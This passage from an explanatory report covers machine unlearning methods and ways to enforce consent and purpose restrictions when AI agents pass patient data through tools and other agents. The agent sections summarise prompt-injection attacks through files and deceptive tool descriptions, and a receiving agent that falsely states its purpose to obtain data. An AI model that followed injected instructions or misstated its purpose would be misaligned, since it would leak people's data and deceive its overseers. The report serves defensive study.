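| Students affected by ten random withdrawals | 10 | About 6.5 |
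| Retraining work after one withdrawal | 100% | About 8% |
| Retraining work after ten random withdrawals | 100% | About 57% |

In tests on small images of handwritten digits, with 32 teachers and 32 students, PURGE made retraining up to about 32 times faster. Accuracy was 97.2 per cent, compared with 97.1 per cent for ordinary distillation with SISA. When a single student learned from 32 teachers on photographs of house numbers, accuracy was 0.18 percentage points below that of ordinary distillation if the teachers accumulated, but 7.35 points below if each new teacher replaced the last. On a harder set of photographs in 100 categories, the teachers themselves were right only 30.5 per cent of the time. Quan and colleagues did not test language models.

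The greater obstacle for the hospital and the firm is that PURGE requires them to cooperate from the beginning. The hospital would have to let the firm query each sub-model separately, tell it which one had changed, and provide new labels, but a firm that distils the model in secret will not ask for this help.

### Sub-models that teach one another

*IDSISA* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) aims to recover some of the accuracy that SISA loses. After a withdrawal, the affected sub-model retrains partly on the predictions of sub-models that never had the withdrawn data. It also tries to group examples that people are likely to delete together into the same few shards.

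Through this teaching, a patient's recording can influence sub-models that were not trained on it directly. Suppose sub-model 3 helps to retrain sub-model 5, which later helps to retrain sub-model 8. If a patient in shard 3 then withdraws, all three sub-models reflect that patient's recording. S K and colleagues therefore keep a dependency graph, with an arrow from each teacher to each sub-model it taught. When someone withdraws, software follows the arrows from the affected shards, and every sub-model it reaches has to be retrained from a checkpoint saved before the withdrawn data influenced it. Only sub-models outside this group may act as teachers.

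S K and colleagues prove that this procedure gives what they call causal exactness. A sub-model is causally exact if the computation that produced it used no deleted example and nothing derived from a sub-model that is not itself causally exact. Causal exactness differs from exact unlearning as defined above because it restricts only what goes into the computation. The result may still differ from a model retrained in the ordinary way, because the other sub-models' predictions shaped it. In tests on three kinds of model, the average difference in outputs was about 0.01, with larger gaps for some inputs.

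The definition is useful for a chain of organisations because it can rest on records of who taught whom, without inspecting the parameters. However, it does not rule out every trace of deleted data. The method uses all the data, including examples that people later delete, to assign examples to shards, and it does not redo the assignment after a withdrawal. S K and colleagues acknowledge that the assignment retains a statistical trace of the deleted examples.

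The tests were small. The researchers split CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into ten shards and removed every picture of a cat. The retrained system still recognised 12.3 per cent of cats, compared with 18.6 per cent for SISA and about 10 per cent for guessing, and it was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than SISA on the remaining categories. On a task with 100 categories, overall accuracy was about 21 per cent, because each sub-model was trained on roughly 50 examples of each category.

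Repeated withdrawals were harder to contain. In a sequence of eight requests designed to strain the system, retraining spread beyond the directly affected shards five times, and twice it reached all ten. The eight requests required 61 sub-model retrainings, compared with the 48 they would have required without the dependencies. To save time, the researchers started each sub-model in this test from a model trained on the full dataset, so the test measures how far retraining spreads but does not produce models free of the deleted data.

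### Replaying a recorded training run

The hospital could also repeat its original training run, leaving out only the withdrawn recordings. Abdullah X (2025) built a system for this, described in *Unlearning at Scale*. During training, software logs the order of the examples, the random seeds and the step sizes, and saves checkpoints. After a deletion, it restores a checkpoint from before the first deleted example and replays training from there, replacing each deleted example with a blank one that doesn't affect the parameters.

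To check the result, X ran the same altered training separately and compared every number. The two versions matched bit for bit on Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters and on a Llama model with about 1 billion. In the largest test, the system deleted 1,013 of 20,256 records and reproduced all 2.8 billion parameters exactly. The two runs shared much of their code, so a bug in that code could have affected both.

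Developers cannot apply the method to an ordinary model after training, because it requires the log and a suitable checkpoint saved during training, as well as the same software and hardware. X tested it only on single graphics processors. The log takes up about 4 megabytes for the largest model, compared with 11 gigabytes for one checkpoint.

Replay saves little time when deletions are scattered. If the deleted data occupied *m* random positions in a single pass over the training set, the system has to replay on average about

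*m* / (*m* + 1)

of the run, even with a checkpoint in the ideal place. One position means half the run, and 20 positions mean 95 per cent. When X deleted a cluster of records near the end, replay covered only the last 41 per cent, but the scattered deletion from the largest model took 3,136 seconds, against 3,183 for the original run. If training passes over the data five times, every recording appears in the first pass, so replay always covers at least 80 per cent.

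X's experiments continued the training of existing models, as the hospital did when it fine-tuned a general model on patients' recordings. Repeating that whole stage took less than an hour on one processor. A hospital that keeps the general model and the remaining recordings may therefore be able to achieve exact unlearning by fine-tuning again, perhaps once a month for all recent withdrawals. Retraining is prohibitively expensive mainly for the company that trained the general model, if its data included a patient's forum posts.

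Patients may not notice any difference in a model's answers after the influence of their data is removed. When X removed the influence of 400 of 4,000 training examples about fictitious authors from the Llama model, the model's scores on those examples barely changed. X draws no conclusion from this because the experiment lacked the comparisons needed to explain the result. But the result is a reminder that a patient cannot confirm a deletion by questioning the model and has to rely on the hospital's records.

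### When the remaining data is unavailable

SISA, PURGE and replay all require the data of the people who did not withdraw. A firm that received only the hospital's parameters does not have that data. It would have to remove the recording's influence using only the model and the recording itself, so the hospital would first have to send the firm the recording the patient wants erased.

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that for some learning methods no algorithm can make this work. Their simplest case is a model that learns a single threshold. Suppose two hospitals each build a model that flags anyone who is silent for a certain share of an interview or more. Each hospital's threshold is the lowest share among the depressed patients in its data.

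| | Depressed patients' silence | Threshold | Correct threshold after the first patient withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.40, 0.42, 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Hospital B | 0.40, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

In both cases the unlearning algorithm receives the same model (0.40) and the same deleted record (0.40), so it must treat them alike. No single threshold is close to both correct ones. The remaining data distinguished the two hospitals, but training discarded that information.

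A model could support later deletions by storing more information about its training data. Radić and colleagues calculate how much more a threshold model would need. A threshold model that learns from *n* examples with *N* possible values ordinarily holds about log(*N*/*n*) bits of information about them. To support the deletion of up to *m* examples, it needs on the order of *m* times as much. With a thousand examples and a million possible values, an ordinary model holds roughly 10 bits, while one that can handle 100 deletions holds about 1,000. A model designed for easy deletion in this sense therefore has to memorise more of the data its developer is supposed to protect.

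The proof covers guarantees that must hold for every possible dataset, and methods of this kind do work in some practical settings. The proof also does not apply to a hospital that has kept its recordings or checkpoints. But keeping them conflicts with another common promise, to delete recordings when a study ends. A hospital that fulfils that promise may be unable to honour a later withdrawal in the model.

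### Deletions that expose other people

Even perfect retraining can harm privacy. If a hospital publishes a total before and after one patient withdraws, anyone can subtract the two figures and learn that patient's value. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a withdrawal can also expose people who never asked to withdraw.

Suppose five patients have depression scores of 4, 7, 11, 15 and 18, and the hospital publishes the median, 11. The patient who scored 15 then withdraws, leaving four scores. If the hospital uses the lower of the two middle values, it now publishes 7, the score of a patient who stayed in the study. The patient who withdrew could not have learned that score otherwise.

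An exact median already reveals someone's score, but deletions can also expose people's data when the original statistic is safe to publish once. Cohen and colleagues give an example. Suppose a hospital counts the records with each diagnosis code and publishes, with some noise, how many of those counts leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. One such figure reveals almost nothing about anyone. Now suppose an attacker controls a multiple of three records for every code, and at most one other person has each code. If the attacker deletes two records with a given code, the attacker's remaining records leave a remainder of 1, so the code adds to the published figure only if another person has it. By doing this for many groups of codes and combining the noisy figures, the attacker can reconstruct almost all of the other people's data.

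That attack requires control of many records. A refined version requires only a few, and the number can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset. The attacks use specially constructed tasks, and Cohen and colleagues do not carry one out on a neural network. Still, the result shows that matching a retrained model does not always protect privacy. This matters most if outsiders can compare versions, as they could if the hospital published a new model after every withdrawal. Less frequent updates would give them fewer comparisons, but a patient who withdrew would have to wait longer for a new model.

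Cohen and colleagues propose requiring that an attacker who sees the first model and then submits deletions learn nothing about the remaining people beyond what that model and the deleted values already reveal. In *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026) instead treat retraining as a way to keep answers up to date. Because this doesn't limit what the answers reveal, they add differential privacy across the whole series of releases. For totals and similar statistics, the combination is essentially as accurate as privacy alone. Each of 1,024 successive releases contains at most 11 separate pieces of noise, none of which depends on the data, so the noise holds no information about anyone whose data has been removed. For other tasks, such as counting how many different values a dataset contains, they prove that the combination can be much less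 accurate on easy cases. They give constructions for statistics, histograms and clustering, but none for training a language model.

### Copies, released models and agents' memories

Even if the hospital retrains perfectly, the firm still has the old parameters. If the hospital once published the model for download, it cannot find everyone who has a copy. Publishing a corrected version may make matters worse for patient 417, because someone who has both versions can look for what changed. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which comparing versions of a model revealed what its developers had removed.

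The survey also covers systems that combine a model with search indexes, caches and memories, where information deleted in one place can survive in another. For example, an old address can be copied from a record into a summary of a customer's profile, and from there into a stored answer. Restoring a backup can also bring back the address after it has been deleted.

Xu and colleagues propose that an organisation list every path through which the information could return and report separately how many it has tested and how many passed. Suppose an insurance applicant withdraws consent and the insurer finds ten such paths in its agent system. If it tests eight and seven pass, it should report that it tested 80 per cent of the listed paths and that 70 per cent of the listed paths passed. If the other two paths run through the screening firm, which says only that it has deleted everything, they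 count as untested. The insurer may not leave them out to improve the result, and the figures don't cover paths it failed to list.

Few experiments have tried to delete data from both an agent's model and its memory. In one, researchers removed 100 items from a medical question-answering agent by deleting them from its memory and changing its parameters. Searches of the memory no longer found the items, and the AUC of a membership inference attack fell from 0.637 to 0.552, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The agent still answered 73 per cent of the questions about the deleted items correctly. Some of those answers may reflect leftover influence from the items, and some may reflect medical knowledge the agent would have had anyway. Separating the two would require a comparison with a model retrained without the items.

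Summaries are a particular problem because agents often write them automatically to save space. In another experiment that Xu and colleagues describe, researchers planted invented secrets in 50 long conversation histories and tried to extract them after deletion. The scores in the table measure how much of the planted text they could still extract word for word from the worst-affected part of the memory.

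| What the researchers did | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted only the original messages | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Also had the agent rewrite its summaries | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Deleted the messages and everything derived from them | 0 | 0 |

If the insurer's agent has noted that an applicant "shows signs of depression", deleting the recording of the phone call leaves the note in place. Deleting the note too would remove the information from that agent's memory. The experiment did not test whether deleted text returned later, which might happen if a second agent had copied the note and sent it back.

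## Enforcing restrictions when agents call tools and other agents

Developers can check every outgoing call before it is sent and block transfers that a restriction forbids. If the insurer's agent never sends its note about an applicant to a second agent, nobody has to track down a second copy later. The check needs to know which restriction applies to the data, but the standard ways of connecting agents don't supply that information.

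### Who may call what

Most agents reach outside programs through a few shared protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data sources. A program called an MCP server gives the agent a list of tools to choose from, such as "fetch a patient record". Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, connects agents to each other. Each agent publishes an Agent Card that describes its skills and gives the address where other agents can send it tasks.

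Both protocols rely on ordinary web security, often OAuth, for access control. Under OAuth, an agent receives a token with a list of scopes, such as "read records", and the server checks the token before it runs a tool. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an MCP token links a client, a user's consent and a set of scopes on a single server. In a hospital, the consenting user would be the employee who connected the agent, not the patient.

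A scope determines whether a researcher's agent may read patient records, but not whether the agent may keep the answer after the session, combine it with other patients' data or pass it to another agent. Kadaboina (2026) points out in *Anumati* that such conditions depend on circumstances and change over time, while a scope is a fixed yes or no. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) finds that MCP has no policy layer for usage permissions or long chains of delegation.

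Some proposals use credentials that an agent can narrow but not widen when it delegates a task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes how cryptography can enforce this. The second agent then cannot fetch more records than the first could, but the credential does not restrict how it uses records it already has.

### One record, four steps

Suppose patient 417 has allowed their data to be used for healthcare research but not shared outside the hospital. A researcher asks an agent to write up the case and send it to a colleague.

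1. **Retrieval.** The agent calls the database's MCP server. The server checks the token and returns the interview transcript as text. The patient's terms are in another column of the database.
2. **Summary.** The agent's language model condenses the transcript into a paragraph.
3. **Second agent.** The agent sends the paragraph over A2A to an outside company's editing agent, which improves the wording and returns it.
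4. **Email.** The agent emails the result to the colleague, who also advises an insurer.

Every access check succeeds, although the third step already breaks the patient's terms. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that data returned through MCP carries no licence or consent terms, so the label is lost at retrieval. An engineer could make the server add the terms to the text it returns, but the model may then leave them out when it writes the summary.

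A2A would not restore the label at the third step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that neither protocol carries consent constraints from one agent to the next. A2A version 1.0.1 (May 2026) allows extensions that add new kinds of data, so developers could create a field for these constraints. But *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) reports that none of the four official example extensions addresses governance.

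### Labels on everything computed from a record

Information-flow control, the technique behind Meta's purpose labels, can prevent this loss. Software outside the language model keeps the labels, so the model doesn't have to remember or understand them. Each item gets a label when it enters the system. If the agent computes a result *y* from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the result gets all their labels:

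L(*y*) = L(*x*₁) ∪ L(*x*₂) ∪ … ∪ L(*x*ₙ)

Before the agent sends *y* to a recipient, the software checks whether every label in L(*y*) permits that recipient. In the example, the transcript and the summary both get the label "patient 417". That label does not permit the outside editing agent, so the software blocks the third step.

A language model combines everything it reads, so software cannot easily tell which record a sentence in a summary came from. The software has to assume that everything the model writes depends on everything in its context. Researchers have therefore tried to keep restricted data out of the model that plans the agent's actions.

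In CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, a model that has seen only the user's request writes a short program, and an interpreter runs it and tracks the data's labels. The program can move a transcript from the database to an email without the planning model reading it. FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, labels data while the agent works. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), FIDES's labels cover both confidentiality (who may receive the data) and integrity (whether the data is trustworthy enough to influence an action). FIDES can also hide a value behind a variable name and reveal it to the model only when necessary.

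### GAAP

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to agents that work for one person over many tasks. Its system, GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), does not assume that the language model is reliable or even honest. GAAP treats the company that runs the model as another outside recipient, so users should refer to private data by name, writing "given my age" instead of "as a 20-year-old". GAAP then looks up the age when a tool needs it.

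GAAP handles a request as follows:

1. The model writes a plan in a simple language of numbered instructions. Each instruction is a tool call or an "if" statement, and it can refer to an earlier result by number without containing the data.
2. An interpreter, normally on the user's own computer, runs the plan. It labels each private item with the item's name and copies the labels to every result that depends on it.
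3. Before a tool call, the interpreter works out who would receive the data. For an email, this includes the person at the address.
4. It looks up whether the user has allowed each labelled item to go to that recipient. If there is no entry, it pauses and asks, for example whether the contents of a certain file may go to a certain address. It normally saves the answer for next time.
5. It logs each disclosure, with the item, the recipient, the time and the contents of the call.

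GAAP also uses the log to label data that comes back. If the user had allowed the transfer to the editing agent, GAAP would assume that anything the agent later returned might contain patient 417's data and would label it accordingly, even in a separate task weeks later. Short descriptions of each tool, called annotations, prevent some unnecessary labels, for instance by specifying that a food-ordering service returns the list of dishes but never the password.

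An agent can also leak information through its actions. If a plan sends a blank email only when the patient has depression, the email reveals the diagnosis. GAAP therefore labels every instruction that runs only if a condition on private data is met. It also labels the errors that blocked calls return, so an attacker cannot learn anything from which calls fail.

The researchers tested GAAP on 20 tasks with 48 tools, using seven attacks on each task. The attacks reached the agent through files, listings and text already in its context. None succeeded against GAAP, while all seven succeeded on at least some tasks against an unprotected agent. Five succeeded on some tasks when a second language model judged each call, and five did against Conseca, a defence in which an isolated model writes rules for the calls. The researchers did not test CaMeL against the attacks, because doing so would have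 required putting the private data in the prompt.

This protection raised the average time per task on two public test suites from 28 to 188 seconds and the total cost of the runs from $28.25 to $80.78, largely because the model wrote plans for situations that never arose. GAAP completed two fewer of the researchers' own 20 tasks than the unprotected agent. It did about as well as that agent on one public suite and 10 per cent worse on the other. On both public suites, the researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so these results don't show how many tasks would fail if users often refused.

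| | CaMeL | FIDES | GAAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the disclosure rules | Developer, in advance | Developer, in advance | User, as the need arises |
| Requires a trusted planning model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can change its plan after seeing results | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps disclosure rules for later tasks | No | No | Yes |

Stanley and colleagues designed the comparison in the table to show what GAAP adds. GAAP protects only confidentiality, so an attacker could still make its agent delete a file. CaMeL and FIDES also try to stop untrusted text from making an agent take harmful actions.

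GAAP's guarantee assumes accurate annotations. It doesn't cover private data that the user types into a request, or anything a permitted recipient does afterwards. Each permission specifies only an item and a recipient, not a purpose, so if the researcher allows a transcript to go to the screening firm, that permission covers both a clinical study and a pricing product.

A more basic mismatch is that GAAP relies on permission from the agent's user, even when the data is about someone else. Stanley and colleagues designed it for people who control their own passport numbers and passwords, but the researcher in the example controls a patient's medical history. The hospital would have to load the patients' terms into the permissions database in advance and stop researchers from overriding them.

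With that change, GAAP could implement some of the AEPD's recommendations. The Spanish regulator suggests requiring an express action by the user before an agent sends data to third parties or in bulk. It also recommends logs that show where data came from, who used it and for what purpose. GAAP's log shows who received a transcript, which the hospital needs to know if it has to notify recipients of an erasure under Article 19 of the GDPR. But the log does not record the purpose, and because it includes the contents of each call, it holds another copy of the data that must also be erased.

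### When one record labels everything

Suppose the agent reads 30 transcripts and then books a meeting room to discuss them. If the same model writes the booking request, the request gets all 30 patients' labels, even though it contains only a date and a room number. A strict check then blocks the booking unless all 30 allow sharing with the booking service. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, an extreme case of the label creep that Meta encountered. Once every piece of data has every label, the labels no longer help anyone decide what to release.

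GAAP reduces the problem by letting most data bypass the planning model. No task in its own test suite failed because of excess labels, though GAAP applies a single user's permissions rather than the differing terms of 30 patients. But the planning model has to write instructions for data it hasn't seen. In one test, the plan used a separate model to find the latest email about resetting a password. That model picked a message from an unsafe address, and the rest of the plan used the message without checking it. An agent that could read the messages itself might have noticed the mistake, but everything it did next would have inherited their labels.

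The alternative is to let someone remove a label, as Meta does through reclassification. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that cautious labelling can make agents unusable unless there are safe, automated rules for removing labels. A simple rule might drop the labels from any booking request that contains only a date, a time and a room number. An engineer can inspect such a rule, but a compromised model could still encode a little information in the time it chooses. The rule also helps only with cases the engineer foresaw.

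Users can decide unforeseen cases, but they tire of questions. Across 100 tasks, GAAP averaged 1.5 questions to the user per task, compared with 3.8 when it did not save the answers. Conseca averaged only 0.2, because its agent often treated a disclosure as safe without asking the user. One task near the start produced 57 questions without saved answers and 7 with them.

Software could try to predict the user's answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, surveyed 205 people about what an assistant should share, and trained a system that predicted their choices with 85.1 per cent accuracy. Those choices were themselves an imperfect guide, because people often granted more or less access than the task needed. Stanley and colleagues accept that replacing the user's decisions with predictions would remove GAAP's guarantee.

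A language model can also compare the outgoing text with the restricted records. FLOWSEAL, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), does this when it doesn't recognise the recipient. This can catch a paraphrase that a search for names would miss, but whether the text is released then depends on the model's judgement. In *SafeFlow* (2026), the model only points out relevant passages, and fixed rules determine whether the data may leave.

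### Tying each tool to a purpose

Unlike GAAP's permissions, a run-time compliance monitor can take into account the purpose for which data is used. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) introduces C-Trace, a monitor that checks every message and tool call before it takes effect. The organisation first writes a policy that assigns each tool a purpose and lists the categories of data that each purpose requires. For a clinical agent, "treatment" might require a date of birth, an email address, health data and an order number.

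C-Trace turns four GDPR principles into rules about the sequence of events:

- **Consent:** if a purpose depends on consent, a consent event for that purpose must come before the data is used.
- **Purpose limitation:** every purpose must be on the declared list.
- **Data minimisation:** a tool call may contain only the categories that its purposes require.
- **Erasure:** after a person requests erasure, no later event may disclose that person's identifier.

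Only the organisation's own consent system can create a consent event. If someone types "I already consented to marketing yesterday", the monitor treats this as ordinary text and blocks the marketing email. Depending on the settings, the monitor can also remove an unnecessary data category from a call and let the rest through. Every decision goes into an audit log.

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents, with 400 hostile conversations per agent and a model instructed never to refuse. They compared C-Trace with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that recognises personal details in text but keeps no history of the conversation. The table shows how many of 100 attempts at each kind of violation succeeded against the clinical agent.

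| Attempted violation | No monitor | Presidio | C-Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use without consent | 50 | 46 | 0 |
| Use for an undeclared purpose | 73 | 69 | 0 |
| Collection of unnecessary data | 85 | 46 | 0 |
| Disclosure after an erasure request | 40 | 40 | 0 |

C-Trace also blocked none of the harmless conversations. These perfect scores assume that the software identifies every category of data correctly. Under that assumption, C-Trace catches every violation by construction. When the researchers randomly hid 10 per cent of the categories from the monitor, it missed up to 12 per cent of the violations, depending on the agent and the rule. With half the categories hidden, it missed up to 60 per cent. When they added wrong categories at a rate of 10 per cent, it flagged up to 16 per cent of harmless traffic.

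The purpose rule missed nothing in these tests because it checks the purpose assigned to the tool, not the content of the call. But this also means that if the hospital assigns the purpose "clinical research" to the tool that contacts the editing agent, C-Trace approves the call whatever the outside company does with the text. The erasure rule has a similar weakness because it looks for an identifier, so it could miss a description of the hospital's only deep-sea diver.

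The rules are also only one interpretation of the law. The researchers gave a language model the text of the GDPR and asked it to judge a sample of the violations independently. Its judgements matched the rules in 88 per cent of cases overall, but in only 71 per cent of those about consent.

A policy like C-Trace's could help organisations meet expectations set by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a report on agentic AI, states that organisations must have a clear purpose for the information an agent uses, and should not give the agent access to information just because it might be useful later. The ICO also warns that organisations may define purposes so broadly that they cover every possible operation. C-Trace cannot detect this, so a hospital that assigned every tool the purpose "patient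 services" would pass the purpose check every time.

The AEPD suggests letting people give and withdraw consent separately for each category of data, type of processing and recipient, even when an agent uses data from several organisations. C-Trace covers categories and purposes, while GAAP covers individual items and recipients. A hospital that wanted to offer patients all three choices would need to combine the two.

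### Limiting an agent to what the user asked for

An agent often has broader access than its current task requires. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes issuing a short-lived certificate for each request. If a hospital researcher asks for a summary of this month's interviews, the server creates a certificate that allows reading and summarising those interviews but not exporting them. The server hides the tools that the certificate doesn't cover, then checks the contents of each call against the certificate. Only the researcher's message can authorise an action, so an instruction hidden in a transcript can't authorise exporting all records. The certificate can narrow the permissions set by the hospital's general policy but can't widen them.

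Zhu and Wang ran 306 trials with three language models, of which 198 involved attacks or ambiguous requests. The system completed no unsafe actions, but it accepted 40 unsafe drafts for human review. In 24 cases, the draft went beyond the amount or the records in the original request. In the other 16, a deceptive tool description led the model to create something it should not have. A busy reviewer might approve such a draft.

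The models were better at identifying the kind of action requested than its limits. In a separate test, they identified the action correctly in 73 to 85 per cent of requests, but the exact records in only 18 to 58 per cent. When Zhu and Wang recalculated the main results with stricter rules for amounts and records, none of the 40 unsafe drafts remained, but they had written those rules after studying the failures.

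The system was also of little practical use in these trials. Of 108 harmless requests, it completed none without human review and produced drafts for only 36, or 15 under the stricter rules. Most of the others failed because the model wrote a malformed call. The study did not test the same models without certificates, so it is unclear how much of the safety came from the certificates rather than the underlying draft system.

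Zhu and Wang state that a certificate does not prove that later uses of the returned data fit a privacy purpose. The summary remains after the certificate expires. The certificate also reflects what the researcher wants, so the hospital would have to write the patients' terms into its general policy. The certificate's main benefit to patients is that fewer records leave the database.

### Recorded promises between agents

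Kadaboina's Agent Consent and Adherence Protocol, an extension to MCP and A2A, addresses what the receiving agent does. It uses three kinds of record. Suppose the hospital runs an agent that answers research queries, and the screening firm wants its own agent to use it.

1. The hospital publishes a **policy document**, a numbered version of its terms in which each clause is a permission, a prohibition or an obligation. The clauses use vocabulary from ODRL where possible.
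2. The firm's agent returns a **consent record** with an entry for every clause, stating whether it understood the clause and whether it disputes it. The hospital blocks any tool that a disputed clause governs, and the rest remain available.
3. Before each call, the firm's agent sends an **adherence event**, which names the relevant clause, gives a decision (permit, deny or escalate) and explains the reasoning.

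Each record links to the one before it, so an auditor can trace a call back to the exact wording in force at the time. If the hospital changes its terms, or the firm changes its agent's model or tools, the agent has to consent again. Kadaboina had earlier built a similar chain for human users at a consumer technology company. The median user there spent under four seconds on the acceptance screen, whereas an agent can process every clause.

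To check the design, Kadaboina wrote it as states and transitions in TLA+, a language for specifying systems, and ran a program that explored every reachable state within limits of three policy versions, two changes to the agent's capabilities and four adherence events per period of consent. All nine properties held, including that no call happened without a consent record, that no call relied on a disputed clause, and that a change of terms eventually led to a new consent record. This establishes that the rules satisfy these properties within those limits, but not that they do so for chains of arbitrary length.

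All nine properties concern the records and the order in which agents create them, not what an agent does with the data it receives. If the firm intends to build an insurance product, its agent can mark the ban on insurance use as understood, give "clinical research" as its purpose and receive the data, and every property would still hold. In Kadaboina's demonstration, the calling agent's request for behavioural profiling was denied and its request for statistical analysis was allowed, but a dishonest agent could have described the profiling as statistical analysis.

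Digital signatures would show who wrote a record and whether anyone had altered it since, but not whether it was true. The protocol has a stricter mode in which the hospital's agent makes the decision, but that agent must still rely on the purpose it receives. Kadaboina acknowledges that the protocol assumes good faith, and argues that a false record at least makes liability clearer than no record does. This helps if the hospital discovers the breach, because it can point to the exact clause the firm accepted. Until then, a complete set of records could give the hospital false confidence.

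The protocol can also enforce a withdrawal of consent only in part. If patients withdraw, the hospital can publish new terms and refuse further calls until the firm's agent accepts them, but the protocol cannot retrieve data the firm already has.

### Attested hardware at the recipient

The hospital could demand evidence of what software the recipient runs. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner normally cannot read or alter. In a procedure called remote attestation, the processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer controls. The hospital could use this as follows:

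1. The hospital and the firm agree on a program that includes the agent, its language model and software that tracks labels.
2. The firm starts the program in a trusted execution environment and sends the hospital the signed hash.
3. The hospital checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the agreed program, and encrypts the record so that only that environment can open it.

A sticky policy can no longer be enforced once the recipient decrypts the data into an ordinary file. Here the decrypted record stays inside a program that the hospital has approved, which can keep the record's labels and refuse forbidden calls. Neither MCP nor A2A includes attestation, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, so the firm would have to agree to it separately. Kadaboina leaves attestation to future work.

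Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is free of errors. The language model also has to run inside a protected environment, because otherwise the transcript leaves that protection when the agent sends it to the model's provider. The party that the hospital wants to restrict owns the machine and so has physical access to it. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used physical access and equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from fully updated machines. A firm with such a key could forge the attestation.

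The hospital could avoid relying on the firm's hardware by running the environment itself and letting the firm's agent work there. The AEPD describes secure processing environments as the strictest way to confine an agent. The provider of such an environment supervises all processing and every export of data. The hospital would have to pay for the environment, and the firm might have to bring its own software and trade secrets to the hospital.

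Either way, something useful has to leave the environment, and the hospital must decide what. If it allows a depression score to reach an insurer, the program cannot control how the insurer uses the score. If it allows trained parameters to leave, they can end up in any product. If the parameters stay inside, every use of the model must go through the approved program, which can refuse customers who are not clinical researchers. An approved customer could still try to distil the model from its answers, so the program would also need to limit how many questions each customer can ask.

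## Training agents to honour restrictions they inherit

A program that checks outgoing calls can refuse an unapproved recipient or an expired permission, but it cannot work out what a patient meant by "only for my care". Those words allow the hospital to send the patient's current medication to the family doctor, but not to sell the recording to an insurer. Many other uses are harder to judge, such as playing the recording to a trainee psychiatrist, or testing software on it that will help treat the same patient next year. An engineer could write a label for each case, but would first have to decide whether the patient's words cover it, and new tasks will raise questions that nobody considered. When an agent makes hundreds of calls a day, its language model has to do much of this interpretation.

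### Contextual integrity

Most research on this kind of judgement uses contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. Five parameters describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the data subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which covers the purpose and conditions of the exchange.

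Suppose a psychiatrist asks the hospital's agent to email a patient's family doctor before a medication review. The table describes the email and lists a change to each parameter that would probably make the email inappropriate.

| Parameter | The email | A change that breaks the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The agent, acting for the psychiatrist | The agent, acting for the hospital's fundraisers |
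| Recipient | The family doctor | The patient's employer |
| Data subject | The patient | The patient's sister, whom the patient described in an interview |
| Type of information | Current medication | A full transcript of the interview |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for the patient's care | In return for payment |

The theory identifies which facts an agent should consider, but it does not supply the norms, which people disagree about. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people to judge messages that AI agents had written. Two people judging the same message agreed 78 per cent of the time on whether it leaked something sensitive. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.56, where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.

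Some disagreement comes from missing context. Yi et al. (2025), in *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, used models' own explanations to find what was unclear about a situation. Clarifying those details improved the models' decisions, raising recall by up to 22.3 per cent. A hospital could likewise use its consent form to ask patients whether "my care" includes training staff.

An explicit restriction can also depart from the usual norm. If a patient forbids the hospital to tell the family doctor anything, the email in the table becomes inappropriate, even though most people wouldn't object to it. A model that has learned only what people usually accept might send it anyway. An agent therefore needs to understand ordinary norms to interpret vague restrictions, but must follow a patient's clear request when it differs from those norms.

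### How often agents share too much

Early privacy tests gave models short written scenarios. PrivacyLens, from 2024, instead gives an agent the record of a task in progress, including the results of its tool calls, and checks whether its final action leaks anything. It found that what models did when carrying out a user's instructions did not always match the privacy norms they could state. AgentDAM tests whether agents that use websites disclose more than a task needs.

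These tests still use mostly prepared context. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports that privacy risks were substantially higher when its researchers turned such fixed tests into live environments.

Tamber and colleagues tested more recent models on 200 scenarios in which the agent has tool results and notes from earlier conversations. Two language models, guided by the human judgements, checked whether each response leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed. The table shows percentages of responses, first with ordinary instructions and then with ones that emphasise privacy.

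| Model | Leaked something | Left something out | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3 → 14.5 | 18.3 → 17.5 | 63.2 → 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1 → 22.8 | 10.8 → 16.5 | 57.9 → 64.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4 → 30.3 | 36.1 → 32.6 | 37.3 → 47.9 |
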